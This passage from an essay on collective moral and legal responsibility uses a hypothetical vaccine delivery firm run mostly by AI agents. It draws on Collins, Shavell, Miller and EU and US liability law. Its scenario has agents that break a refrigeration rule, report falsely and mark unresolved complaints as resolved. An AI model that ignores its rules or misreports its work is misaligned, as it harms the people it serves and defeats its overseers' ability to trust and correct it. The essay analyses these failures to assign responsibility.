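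## Who carries out the organization's duties

Somebody has to keep those records, phone the distributors, sign the checks and find out why the agents changed the route. The firm can do these things only through its members, so its duties don't help the clinics until they fall to people or programs that can carry them out.

Collins argues in *Duties of Group Agents and Group Members* that members may have to do more than their jobs. Her contract doesn't cover her university's investments, but if the university ought to sell its holdings in fossil fuels, she plausibly has some duty to use her position to push for the sale. Job descriptions also tend to be vaguest for the people with the most power. "Be prime minister" gives little guidance in a crisis, and "run the firm" gives little more to a director whose agents have just spoiled a shipment.

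Collins therefore describes *membership duties*, which a person has as a member and fulfils by using their role. Not every way of helping can be a membership duty. She imagines getting a rival university to sell its investments by promising to lower her own university's student ratings in return. Perhaps she ought to do it, but she couldn't owe it as a member, because it would betray her role as a teacher.

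Her account of membership duties has two parts. If the firm has a duty to see that the clinics can vaccinate their patients, then:

1. Each member has a duty to use their role, as appropriate, to get the firm to hand out roles that would be sufficient for the job if enough members performed them.
2. Once the firm has handed out those roles, each member has a duty to use theirs, as appropriate, to see the job done.

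Roles are "sufficient" if they would be enough to fulfill the duty in a high proportion of likely futures, with the proportion depending on the duty's importance. "As appropriate" lets members' roles differ widely, and some members may only have to check that the job needs nothing more from them.

Sometimes no suitable role exists. Collins imagines that the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières has a duty to operate in Syria but no procedures for working in that war. She thinks the charity's duty then becomes a duty to create the roles, and its members have to use their existing positions to put the matter on its agenda. Similarly, presumably none of the delivery firm's agents buys vaccines. The director has to create that role, and if the director hasn't thought of it, the engineer or the bookkeeper has to bring it up.

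### Dividing the work

The firm has four main tasks after the accident, and each calls for a different mix of powers:

| Task | Director | Engineer | Bookkeeper | AI agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compensate the clinics | Decides the amounts and signs the payments | Little to do | Works out each clinic's loss and what the firm can spare | Collect invoices and draft the insurance claim |
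| Replace the doses | Approves the purchase and calls the health authority | Keeps the faulty routing away from the new shipment | Confirms that there is cash for the order | Search for stock, book refrigerated vans and track them |
| Find the fault | Gives the engineer time and money to investigate | Examines the records and reruns the decision | Shows what late deliveries have been costing the firm | Retrieve records and run tests |
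| Change the routing | Changes the aims if they overvalue speed | Reconfigures or stops the agents | Nothing | Follow the new rules and flag doubtful routes |

The agents could do most of the work, some of it faster than any human, but the director has the duty to see it done. An agent's task may be finished once it has ordered 40 boxes of vaccine, but the director's duty lasts until the clinics have doses they can use. Given HurumoAI's false reports, the director should check the result against something the agents didn't write, such as a thermometer reading or a phone call. Forty five-minute calls would take three hours and 20 minutes, and the bookkeeper could make half of them.

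If a human logistics manager instead agreed to replace the doses, the manager would acquire a duty to do so, and the director could reasonably rely on that. If an AI agent can't act on moral reasons, it acquires no duty when the director gives it the task, and the whole duty stays with the director. If it can act on such reasons, it may share the duty, though the director would still need to make sure the doses arrived.

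### What only the firm can do

Suppose the humans each act sensibly but don't coordinate. The director orders replacement doses for Saturday morning. On Friday night the engineer, worried about another accident, shuts down all the routing agents. The doses reach the depot on time but stay there, because with the agents off, nothing can send them to the clinics.

Collins uses a similar problem to argue that an organization's duty is more than the sum of its members' duties. A complicated beach rescue needs several lifeguards to do different jobs at the right times. Each of them can swim, row or drag a boat, but if they haven't settled the roles as a team, nobody knows which part to play and the rescue will almost certainly fail. The team's decision procedure gives it the ability to coordinate the lifeguards reliably, which their individual abilities don't add up to. The team's duty is to coordinate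 them, while each lifeguard's duty is to play a part.

The team ensures that if Sandra doesn't drag the boat to the water, Sandy will, even though it doesn't control exactly who does what. Collins, following the philosopher Anders Strand, calls this *structural control*. This kind of control also helps explain how an organization's duty can survive changes in its membership. If the engineer resigned on Monday, the delivery firm would still have to fix its routing, but someone else would have to do it.

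The firm would still have its duty to the clinics if the director left, and the director can't reconfigure the agents. Both points count against the objection that the duty is really the director's because the director does the coordinating. That objection is more tempting here than in a hospital, since 200 of the firm's 203 members do roughly what someone has configured them to do.

The skeptic is right that the firm's control is fragile. The engineer can quickly replace any agent, but if the director is in the hospital, nobody can sign a payment. A human organization of 200 people would normally have a deputy. Under the first part of Collins's account, the director should give someone else the power to sign before anything goes wrong, and the engineer should teach someone else how to stop the agents. These precautions take little effort, and a firm with only three humans needs them more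 than most.

### When the humans have done enough

Collins argues that whenever an organization fails in a duty, some member has failed in a membership duty. She thus disagrees, at least about duties, with the many philosophers who think a group can go wrong even though none of its members has. She describes three ways this can happen. A member may be careless or malicious. The people who set up the organization may have left out back-up roles or checks. Or a member may reasonably but falsely believe that doing their part would be pointless.

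For example, a Starbucks executive called Sam may reasonably believe that her colleagues will never agree to ensure decent wages for coffee growers, and so do nothing. If they would in fact have joined her, Sam has failed in her duty, though she isn't to blame. Collins compares this to someone who leaves a toddler to drown because they reasonably but wrongly think they would drown too. The belief excuses them, but they still failed in their duty.

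Even if no human in the vaccine case was negligent, the engineer could still have failed blamelessly on Collins's view. The engineer may have reasonably believed that another check on refrigerated routes was unnecessary because the agents had passed every test. So if the firm had a duty to deliver usable vaccines, its failure to do so doesn't yet contradict Collins's claim.

Collins also considers a delivery company whose human drivers all drive at 80, although everyone would be safer at 60. Each driver knows that slowing down alone would lead to dangerous overtaking, and none trusts the others' promises to slow down. Collins looks for the failure among the founders or managers, who should have built trust between the drivers. She concludes that if they couldn't have done so, the company never had a duty to drive at 60, because nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Collins herself, for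 example, has no duty to run 100 kilometers today, however valuable that would be, because her lungs can't sustain it.

A mostly-AI organization is a harder test. Suppose that after the accident the director changes the firm's aims to put patients first. The engineer forbids the agents to reroute refrigerated goods and tests the rule thoroughly. The bookkeeper does everything the role allows. Three weeks later the agents reroute a refrigerated shipment anyway, and it spoils.

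Perhaps the agents failed in duties of their own. An agent that understood why the rule mattered, could have followed it, and broke it to meet a delivery target can be called a member that failed in its duty about as plausibly as a careless human can. But if the rule dropped out of a long chain of messages, the agent is more like faulty equipment. Having a role isn't enough to make it a member, since a conveyor belt has a role in a factory. It isn't even settled that software can be a member of a group agent. *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, an Oxford workshop announcement on PhilEvents, poses this as an open question, along with how such members might affect a group's obligations. Even if an agent did fail in a duty, the clinics would gain little from knowing which one, because it has no money and the engineer may already have deleted it.

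Looking at the founders is usually more useful. This firm's founders gave one engineer 200 agents to supervise and apparently put no independent safeguard in the vans. A temperature alarm that phoned the engineer would have worked whatever the agents decided. However, Collins accepts that founders can't equip an organization for every circumstance, and that demanding this would ask too much of them. With hindsight, an investigator can also think of a safeguard that would have prevented any given accident. If leaving it out always counts as a failure, Collins's claim is true but tells us very little.

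Her remaining argument is that the firm had no duty because it couldn't have done better. This is weaker than it seems, because the firm could have switched the agents off or stopped carrying vaccines. If the humans knew the new rule was unreliable and kept accepting orders, that was an ordinary human failure.

But the humans might have had excellent reasons to trust the rule. Suppose the agents don't understand it but follow it on 999 of every 1,000 refrigerated shipments. Collins requires only control that works by and large, so the firm has enough control to have a duty to keep vaccines cold. The agents have no duties, because they can't act on moral reasons. The humans have done everything their roles required. Then the agents ignore the rule on one shipment.

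Collins could compare this to a storm, which would excuse the firm. But a storm comes from outside, whereas the agents are part of the firm's decision procedure and their choice of route was the firm's choice. It seems more accurate to say that the firm failed in its duty but no member did. This could hardly happen in an organization of humans, because a person who ignored the rule would have failed, even if blamelessly. So Collins's claim probably has exceptions in mostly-AI organizations. She defends it with examples and says she hasn't ruled out counterexamples. The claim is still good advice for investigators, who should look hard for a human who failed before concluding that there wasn't one.

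Collins thinks that an organization's failure often gives it a new duty to put things right, which creates new membership duties whether or not anyone is to blame. After the second spoiled shipment, the engineer would have to protect the clinics by stopping the agents from handling refrigerated goods until someone knew what had happened.

### How much three people must bear

The bookkeeper's duties are limited because the bookkeeper has little power. A bookkeeper who notices that refunds for spoiled goods have doubled should tell the director, and should probably tell the engineer too if the director ignores it. After that, there may be nothing more to do. The director can do far more and is therefore responsible for far more.

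Membership duties also compete with the rest of a person's life. An engineer can reasonably give up a weekend to get vaccines to 40 clinics, but not every night to be on call for 200 agents. If the firm can't operate safely without that, it should hire a second engineer or make fewer deliveries.

It is less obvious why blameless people should give up anything. In *Filling Collective Duty Gaps*, Collins bases their duty on commitments they have made to each other. In her example, Bert and Charles have committed to each other to put on free concerts in the town square. Despite taking reasonable care, Bert drops his piano on Anne's foot, and he can't pay her hospital bill. Charles did nothing wrong, but he has more of a duty to help pay than a stranger does, because his and Bert's commitments include supporting each other's reasonable pursuit of their goal.

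The director and the engineer have plausibly exchanged a commitment to deliver medicine safely, but the bookkeeper may not have made one. Discussing the Mount Erebus crash, *Filling Collective Duty Gaps* suggests that someone who cleaned the airline's cabins might have committed neither to passenger safety nor to profit, and so might owe nothing. This approach is weak because it starts from promises between colleagues, while the people who need help are outside the firm. A clinic would find it odd if its claim on the engineer depended on what the engineer had said to the director. The commitment seems to better explain why the engineer shouldn't leave the director to handle everything alone.

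Collins also answers the complaint that it is unfair to make people pay for what others did. Unfairness between members doesn't cancel what they owe to outsiders, though it can limit the amount. The airline's present employees shouldn't have to become destitute to compensate the victims' families, but they could go without a pay rise.

Dividing the cost is awkward in a mostly-AI organization because few members have any money. If all 203 members of the firm split the missing $300,000 equally, each share would be about $1,500. But the 200 agents have no wages or savings, so the three humans, including the bookkeeper, would have to pay $100,000 each.

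Collins has a better method, which is to divide a group's duty among its members according to the sources of that duty. In her example of the teenagers and their bookcase, if the duty to pay the child's medical bill came entirely from wrongdoing, Tim, the careless one, should pay the whole bill. If wrongdoing counted for twice as much as the ability to help, about 67 percent of the bill would go to whoever had done wrong and 33 percent would depend on ability to pay. She thinks that splitting the bill equally, or only by what each could afford, would be unfair to a friend who had watched her footing the whole time, and would give Tim less reason to watch his.

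Sometimes no member matches the source of the organization's duty. Collins gives the example of a state that must pay reparations for a wrong committed before any of its citizens were born. She would set the missing source aside and scale up the other sources, but only if they are strong enough to justify the payment on their own. Otherwise the members should pay less.

Suppose that repairing the harm would cost the firm's three humans $30,000 in lost pay. Suppose also that half the weight of the firm's duty comes from its responsibility for the outcome, 30 percent from its capacity to help and 20 percent from the benefits of its business. If none of the humans is individually responsible for the outcome, the full $30,000 is divided between the other two sources in the same proportion, with 60 percent ($18,000) for capacity and 40 percent ($12,000) for benefit. If the director receives 60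 percent of the human payroll, the engineer 30 percent and the bookkeeper 10 percent, they would bear $7,200, $3,600 and $1,200 of the benefit part. Their shares of the capacity part would depend on their savings.

These numbers are invented, and Collins says that precise weights will rarely be plausible. It is harder to say whether capacity and benefit alone could justify taking $30,000 from three people who did nothing wrong, earn ordinary wages and gained nothing from the spoilage. Freezing their salaries for a year might be fair, but asking for much more probably wouldn't be. The director and the engineer mainly owe the clinics work, and the rest of the money will have to come from owners, insurers or someone else.

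### Whether the humans could manage without the firm's duty

Storrs-Fox argues that in many mixed organizations, the humans don't form a group that could hold the duty instead of the firm. A company's left-handed employees, for example, don't form a group agent, because they have no goals of their own as a group and nothing coordinates them apart from the company. Replacing all the right-handed employees with AI agents wouldn't change that. The mixed organization may therefore be the only group agent.

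Storrs-Fox makes this point about blame, but it also applies to duties. Whether it is true of the delivery firm depends on how the three humans work. If they meet every Monday and make decisions together, they could well be a small group agent with 200 pieces of equipment. If the director reads summaries from the agents, the engineer answers alerts, and the two speak once a month, they are more like the left-handed employees. Many mostly-AI firms will probably drift toward the second arrangement, since much of their appeal is that they can run without constant meetings.

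Björnsson (2019), in *Collective responsibility and collective obligations without collective moral agents*, thinks that people can share an obligation without forming a collective agent. In one example, 15 children on air mattresses are drifting out to sea, and three of them have a parent on the beach. Each parent could swim out and save one child, or any two parents could launch a lifeboat and save all 15. If none of the three cares about the other 12 children, no parent can save everyone, so none is individually obligated to do so. Yet it seems clear that the three together ought to save all the children.

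On his account, a group is obligated to do something if and only if doing it is morally important and the members would ensure, in a normal way, that it gets done if they cared as much as morality can demand of them. The three humans at the delivery firm could satisfy this condition even if they have never held a meeting. If the director and the engineer cared enough about the clinics' patients, one would find the money, the other would make the routing safe, and they would talk to each other before Saturday.

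The account also explains obligations that nobody plans to fulfill. Björnsson imagines tired commuters on a small ferry, which would capsize if many of them moved sideways in step. They ought not to capsize it, and they don't have to organize to avoid doing so. Similarly, much of the humans' care for the firm's customers would consist of ordinary habits, such as reading complaints instead of leaving them to the agents.

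But if the agents might ignore a rule however much the humans care, then caring doesn't ensure safe delivery, and under Björnsson's formula the humans have no shared obligation to achieve it. Humans would then owe less as they gave up control. Björnsson could answer that people who cared enough wouldn't have given up so much control. That is often true, but the humans in the vaccine case had, by assumption, good reason to hand over the routing.

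Erin Miller's *With group power comes great (individual) responsibility* (2021) goes further and does without collective responsibility. She argues that acting in a group raises the standard of care for individuals, because their decisions have wider effects. A one-in-a-million risk that a part will fail hardly matters to a driver who buys one, but a manufacturer that buys a million should expect about one failure. Members with the knowledge and authority to shape a group's rules also have what she calls *caretaker responsibility*. Because a group can't exercise moral care by itself, these members have to design and maintain its procedures, much as parents train and restrain small children. She suggests that something similar may apply to people who use AI agents.

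Miller's main example is a car company that fits an unsafe ignition switch. One of its three safety engineers objects, another has doubts, and the senior engineer is confident. They vote, the senior engineer writes a single report, and the board approves the switch by nine votes to one. Six drivers die. Miller blames the senior engineer for not reconsidering, but she also blames whoever designed a process that had so few reviewers and allowed no dissenting reports or appeals. In a variation, the engineer who objected keeps protesting until the company demotes her. Miller thinks it would be wrong to assign this engineer a share of collective blame merely because she belongs to the company.

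This suits the delivery firm because it picks out the director and the engineer as caretakers, but not the bookkeeper. It also gives particular people a reason to act, whereas if "the firm" is responsible, everyone may wait for someone else. Erin Miller adds that the standard rises with experience. The first accident of its kind may be excusable, but if it happens again, even at another company, somebody has probably not taken enough care.

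However, caretaker responsibility mostly explains whom to blame, and in the vaccine case the caretakers took enough care. Miller allows that a company can still owe compensation for other reasons, such as its ability to pay or a promise it made. In that case the firm has a duty, and the caretakers must carry it out. Without that duty, it would be hard to explain why the director should send the clinics the firm's $350,000. The money doesn't belong to the director, and the director's good character doesn't entitle the clinics to it.

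### A duty that belongs to the engineer

Membership duties end when membership does. If the engineer takes another job the day after the accident, the engineer no longer has a role to use and, on Collins's account, has no duties left as a member. Many people would still feel that the engineer shouldn't just walk away.

*Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) uses *moral entanglement* to explain why people can have reason to take on obligations for what someone else did. Moral entanglement arises when it is unclear where one's own agency ends and another's begins. When a child angrily pours gravy over a cousin at a family dinner, we expect the parents to apologize and help clean up, while a diner at the next table can simply disapprove. The parents have shaped the child over years, so the child's behavior is neither fully theirs nor fully separate from them. That gives them reason to take on some of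 the obligations they would have had if they had poured the gravy themselves.

Goetze applies this to the people who build and deploy autonomous systems. They choose the training data, decide what the system should aim for, and judge when it is ready. When the system does something none of them intended, their choices still contributed to the result. The delivery firm's engineer configured the agents and decided they had passed their tests. Even if no one can fairly blame the engineer, the engineer has reason to help the clinics understand what happened and to help put it right, and this remains true if the engineer leaves the firm.

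Entanglement comes in degrees, and Goetze thinks only the stronger kind creates obligations. The weaker kind gives a person some reason to take responsibility, but other reasons can outweigh it. An employee who had no part in the harm, such as the bookkeeper, may be only weakly entangled with what the company did.

Goetze measures how strongly a person is entangled by how central the connection is to their identity. An engineer who is proud of the work would then owe the clinics more than one who has never cared about it, which seems backwards. A better measure would be how much a person's choices shaped the system. The engineer is strongly entangled by that measure, and so is the director, who set the aims that the agents were pursuing when they changed the route.

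An engineer who has left would have only a modest obligation. The firm's new engineer may need to know why the routing rules look the way they do, or which tests the agents nearly failed. The former engineer should take the new engineer's calls and answer honestly, even if the answers are embarrassing. But the former engineer wouldn't have to pay for the vaccines, since they never had the firm's money and can no longer work on its agents.

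## Who pays when the organization cannot or will not

The former engineer never had the firm's money, and the firm doesn't have enough to cover the $900,000 the clinics lost. Its $350,000 and the $250,000 from its insurer leave $300,000 unpaid, or $7,500 for each of the 40 clinics. The firm's promise to deliver usable vaccines may explain why it owes the clinics the unpaid $300,000, even though it can't pay them.

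A firm that can't pay for all the harm it might do also has less reason to prevent that harm.

### How a lack of money weakens the reason to take care

Economists call someone *judgment proof* if they can't pay everything they are liable for. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of harm. That person can lose only $30,000, so the other $70,000 gives them no reason to be careful.

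Suppose the delivery firm has a 10 percent chance each year of spoiling a $900,000 shipment. For $20,000 a year it could put temperature alarms in its vans, which would cut the chance to 7 percent. The alarms would reduce the expected harm by 3 percent of $900,000, or $27,000, so they are worth the price. Whether a firm that cares only about its own money would buy them depends on its insurance:

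| Insurance | Loss that counts for the firm | Yearly saving from alarms | Buys them? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $350,000 | $10,500 | No |
| $250,000, priced by risk | $600,000 | $18,000 | No |
| Full $900,000, priced by risk | $900,000 | $27,000 | Yes |
| Full $900,000, at a flat price | $0 | $0 | No |

Insurance is "priced by risk" if the insurer charges a firm less when it becomes safer. With the $250,000 policy, the alarms would lower the premium by $7,500 and the firm's own expected loss by $10,500, which together is still $2,000 less than the alarms cost. With full cover, the firm has no losses of its own to reduce, but the alarms would cut a fair premium from $90,000 to $63,000. If the insurer instead charged the same premium with or without the alarms, full insurance could make the firm less careful than no insurance. The fully insured firm wouldn't buy the alarms even for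 $5,000, although an uninsured firm would.

The firm is unlikely to buy full cover unless it has to. About 61 percent of the premium would pay for losses above $350,000, which the firm would never bear itself. Full cover and alarms would together cost it $83,000 a year, compared with an expected $35,000 if it goes without both. A firm that fears ruin might pay extra for safety, but Shavell shows that even cautious parties stop buying insurance when their assets are low enough.

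A firm with few assets may also carry vaccines when it shouldn't. If it earns $50,000 a year from them, it comes out ahead because its own expected loss is only $35,000, even though the expected harm is $90,000. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

These figures assume strict liability, under which the firm pays whether or not it was at fault. A negligence rule would give it a stronger incentive to buy the alarms. If courts treated the alarms as part of reasonable care, a firm that bought them would owe nothing after an accident. It would avoid its whole expected loss of $35,000 for $20,000, so it would buy the alarms even without insurance. But the vaccines would still spoil 7 percent of the time, and the clinics could recover nothing.

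A real director may care about patients and buy the alarms anyway. The problem could be worse in a firm whose agents do the purchasing, because an agent told to minimize costs might do this calculation exactly and act on the answer.

### Where the other $300,000 could come from

The possible backstops differ in how much they can pay and in how they affect the firm's behavior before an accident:

| Backstop | What it would fund | Conduct it encourages |
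| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner | The shortfall, if the owner is rich enough | Closer supervision, or hiding assets |
| AI developer | The shortfall, in most cases | Safer models |
| Compulsory insurance | Losses up to the required cover | Care that the insurer can check |
| Bond | The amount posted in advance | Care, in proportion to the amount |
| Industry fund | Whatever the liable firm can't pay | Little, if every firm contributes the same |
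| State | Whatever taxpayers will accept | Little, unless it also regulates |

Compulsory insurance works well only if the insurer can tell how careful the firm is. Shavell notes that insurers can cheaply verify a safety device but may find it hard to judge how well a utility trains its operators. An insurer could likewise inspect the alarms, but it would struggle to judge whether 200 agents will keep vaccines refrigerated. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary Li says that thin audit trails and unpredictable behavior make agents hard to underwrite. List mentions Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka's proposal for an "ethical black box", a kind of flight recorder for a system's sensor data and internal states. An insurer could make one a condition of cover, though it would be more useful for explaining accidents than for predicting them.

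Shavell (2005) also argues, in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, that requiring firms to hold minimum assets or buy liability insurance tends to be undesirable when the victims are their own customers, because customers can consider the risk when deciding what to buy. The clinics bear the last $300,000 of the loss, so the alarms would save them an expected $9,000 a year. If they paid the firm that much more for deliveries with alarms, its total gain under the $250,000 policy would rise from $18,000 to $27,000, and it would buy the alarms. This works only if the clinics can find out which firms have alarms and how much difference the alarms make. It also leaves out the patients, who have no contract with the firm and may never learn its name. Compulsory insurance still seems justified for medicines, mainly to protect patients.

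A bond is money that the firm or its owner deposits with someone else before the firm starts work. A $300,000 bond from the owner would exactly cover the shortfall. Together with the firm's own $350,000, it would put $650,000 at stake, so without insurance the alarms would save $19,500, which is $500 less than they cost. Adding the risk-priced policy would raise the saving to $27,000. A bond gives the firm a reason to be careful even if nobody can monitor the agents. But if the firm funded the bond from its existing $350,000, the clinics would gain only the assurance that nobody could spend the money first.

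A regulator could go further and require every vaccine carrier to hold $900,000. That would shut out the delivery firm, even though its expected harm with alarms is $63,000 a year and its deliveries might be worth far more. Shavell similarly objects that asset requirements for chemical plants exclude companies that could afford the expected losses but not the worst possible one.

On Shavell's account, making the owner or developer liable helps to the extent that they have assets and can control the firm. An owner who appoints the director can insist on alarms, but a 1 percent shareholder can't. The developer can improve the model but may never find out what is in a customer's vans. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Anat Lior says that the leading AI labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies that host or deploy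 a model may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. Giving the lab primary responsibility seems fair if the model lost track of the refrigeration instructions, but less fair if the director's aims gave too much weight to speed.

An industry fund would be cheap. If 2,000 delivery firms each paid $150 a year, the fund would have $300,000, enough for one such shortfall. But a firm with alarms would pay the same as a firm without them. The fund could charge careless firms more. It could also pay the clinics at once and collect from the delivery firm over several years, so the firm would still owe its debt. Shavell mentions funds of this kind for people injured in car accidents, including one in New Jersey that car insurers contributed to.

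The state may be the only payer that can act before the clinics run out of doses, but its money comes from people who had nothing to do with the delivery. It can also require alarms. The firm would then have to buy them even if it had little to lose, provided the regulator knew that alarms were the right precaution. Because each policy has flaws, Shavell favors combining them. For vaccine carriers, a sensible combination might be a modest bond, compulsory insurance that depends on having alarms, and a fund for whatever remains.

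### Licensing the system or suing it

List would deal with the problem before the firm makes its first delivery. Regulators should allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the system itself is fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take over full responsibility for what it does. List adds that assets, guarantees or insurance may have to back this up. If nobody can realistically make a system responsible but people still want to use it, List suggests strict liability for its owners or operators. The aim is to stop anyone from escaping the consequences of a risky decision by claiming "the algorithm did it".

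Vaccine delivery would presumably count as high-stakes, so the firm would need a license. The first condition would be hard to check. According to List, writing moral rules into a system makes it easier to verify but is very hard to do well. Training it on examples of good decisions may capture human judgment better but makes it harder to verify. The second condition is easier to check, but it doesn't help much if the representative is poor. If the director took over the firm's liability and had $40,000 in savings, the clinics would still be $260,000 short. The financial backing that List treats as a possible addition is therefore the most important part of the proposal for the clinics, because even a firm with excellent moral judgment may not have the money to pay them.

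Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, worry about a case in which there is no representative at all. They imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms someone. They suggest following maritime law, which lets a claimant sue a ship because ships can do great damage and their owners may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies. A court can "arrest" the ship and, if the owner doesn't come forward to settle the claim, have the ship or its cargo sold. Similarly, a court could seize an AI agent's money or halt its software.

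The obvious alternative is to require every AI system to have a human or corporate sponsor. Leibo and colleagues distinguish two forms of sponsorship. Under *ownership*, the AI is property. The owner may use, sell or delete it, and others hold the owner responsible. Under *guardianship*, the AI is a limited legal person. Its guardian manages its affairs for its benefit and represents it in legal matters, much as a board of directors owes its duties to the company.

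They think neither is enough. The sponsor may deny liability by arguing that they neither controlled nor foresaw what the AI did, and the AI can't be sued because it isn't a legal person. The sponsor may also die, disappear or be impossible to identify. Lawmakers could address the first problem without creating a new kind of legal person by making sponsors strictly liable, as List suggests. The second problem is more serious because strict liability doesn't help if nobody can find the sponsor.

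The delivery firm, by contrast, is a registered company with a director and a bank account, so the clinics can already sue it. Making each of its 200 agents a legal person as well would add 200 defendants but no money to compensate the clinics. The comparison with ships is also limited, because a ship is valuable and unique, while a routing agent may be a copy of a commercial model with some instructions and a memory, and might sell for very little. Leibo and colleagues therefore suggest that seizure could instead target the agent's registration, meaning its right to do business.

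Leibo and colleagues also propose that AI agents hold registered capital or insurance in something like an escrow account. Their model is the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner could set aside for a slave to trade with, and which capped the owner's liability. The cap is a drawback for the clinics, because if the delivery firm's owner could limit its liability to a $350,000 fund, the firm would have the weak incentives that Shavell describes. Leibo and colleagues also assume that someone already holds the companies behind the underlying models accountable. That is a large assumption in the vaccine case, where the developer may be the only party that could easily pay $300,000.

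### Whether paying makes the firm a bearer of duties

If the clinics' lawyers empty the firm's account, that alone doesn't show that the firm had a duty, because seizure requires only that the firm own something, not that it can act on moral reasons. A court can likewise sell a ship to pay for a broken dock, though nobody thinks the ship had a duty to mend the dock.

This distinction matters in practice, though Leibo and colleagues would probably disagree. As pragmatists, they judge any supposed distinction by whether it makes a practical difference, and they think we should give AI systems whatever obligations prove useful. Once the court has sold the ship, there is nothing more to get from it. But after the clinics have received $600,000, the delivery firm can still look for cheap replacement doses, warn other clinics about the route and pay the rest out of next year's income. It can do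 these things even if no clinic sues, which matters to a small clinic for which a lawyer would cost more than the missing $7,500.

Responding to the threat of seizure isn't the same as having a duty either. Leibo and colleagues cite an argument by Salib and Goldstein that sanctions can deter AI systems with property rights because they have something to lose. Sanctions may well deter an agent that merely compares costs. A firm run by such agents would pay the clinics when paying was cheaper than a lawsuit and stop when it wasn't. To the clinics, it would be a source of money with some useful incentives. The original delivery firm is more than that as long as its director acts on better reasons than cost.

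### The law in December 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), counts software as a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It covers products that enter the market or go into service after December 8, 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs earlier ones. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to write it into national law.

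Under the new directive, a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it wasn't negligent. The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult and the injured person shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption. Courts also have to consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. A manufacturer that still controls the product's software can't escape liability by showing that the defect came from a later update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety.

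The directive probably wouldn't help the clinics, because it compensates only natural persons and doesn't cover property used exclusively for professional purposes, such as a clinic's stock of vaccines. The clinics would have to rely on their contract and on national law, which the directive leaves in place. A patient who fell ill because of defective routing software might have a claim under the directive. The delivery firm could even face that claim itself, because the directive treats a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer. If the liable company is insolvent, member states may compensate victims through a special scheme, preferably without public money. Such a scheme would resemble an industry fund, but only for the injured people whom the directive covers.

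The EU has abandoned a second proposal. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page, the European Commission proposed this directive in September 2022. It would have let courts presume that an AI system had caused the damage unless the defendant showed otherwise, and order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In 2020 the Parliament had asked for strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI, which is closer to what the clinics need. By May 2025 its internal market committee was calling the Commission's proposal premature and unnecessary. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports that the Official Journal published the formal withdrawal on October 6, 2025.

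In the United States, Congress has moved slowly, and its debate over a "duty of care" has mostly been about children's use of online platforms. Axios describes lawsuits under existing law as one of the main ways to get redress. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to show that a company was negligent in how it tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its system. If the developer in the vaccine case was as careful as the three humans, the clinics would get nothing from it by suing for negligence.

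The delivery firm's position is clearer. Li writes that the law attributes AI agents' actions to their owners. More than one company can be liable. In 2024 a California court let a discrimination case go ahead on the theory that both an employer and Workday, which supplied its screening software, could be directly liable.

State legislatures have done more about AI personhood than about compensation. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have enacted laws against AI personhood, and Oklahoma's House passed a bill 94 to 2 in March 2026. Tennessee is probably the fourth state with such a law. JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reported in April that the Tennessee legislature had passed a bill, and AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) says the governor signed it, though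 The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending in June. An Ohio bill would also deny AI systems legal rights as managers or property owners, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition*. In Kentucky, a legislator has proposed barring people from using AI to avoid criminal liability, according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026).

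Hoel and Aguirre (2026) say in *The Rights Monster* that Delaware is exploring a type of company that an AI agent would run entirely by itself. They oppose this because they expect rights for machine-only corporations to lead step by step to humans losing power. They would require that natural persons control AI systems, that those systems be registered, and that their decisions be readable in court.

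None of the bans on personhood would free the delivery firm from its debts, because the company, not its agents, is the legal person. The bans would make it harder to follow Leibo and colleagues' suggestion of registering an ownerless agent as a defendant. But a state could still seize the agent's money or software as property and require a bond before anyone switched the agent on. States that pass a ban still have to decide who pays, because the ban doesn't give a clinic anyone else to collect from.

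### When the firm has money and does nothing

Suppose the firm still has its $350,000, but the clinics have received nothing. The agents have marked the clinics' emails as resolved, and the director hasn't looked. The clinics can sue, and if they win, the court can order the bank to pay them from the firm's account, whether or not the agents understand the judgment or agree with it.

Getting the firm to change its routing is harder, because someone has to do the work. A court can order the firm to stop rerouting refrigerated goods and fine it for each day it disobeys. It can also threaten to jail the director for defying the order, even though the director did nothing wrong when the first shipment spoiled. Shavell mentions imprisonment as a way to influence people who would not take enough care if they could lose only their assets. An all-AI firm has nobody to imprison. Its agents might respond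 to a fine of $1,000 a day if they weigh costs and keep track of the order. It would be safer to address the order to an outsider as well, such as the company that hosts the agents, which could block them from changing refrigerated routes.

If orders don't work, a court could put an outside manager in charge, with the director's power to sign payments and the engineer's access to the agents. The manager could set money aside for the clinics, replace the routing agents and require human approval for risky changes. None of this requires finding the firm blameworthy. Leibo and colleagues regard reform as perhaps the most important purpose of sanctions, and reform may be easier here than in an ordinary company. An engineer can change the instructions of 200 agents in an afternoon, whereas 200 employees would need training and might resist. Finding out what to change is the difficult part, and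 the manager would need good records to do it.

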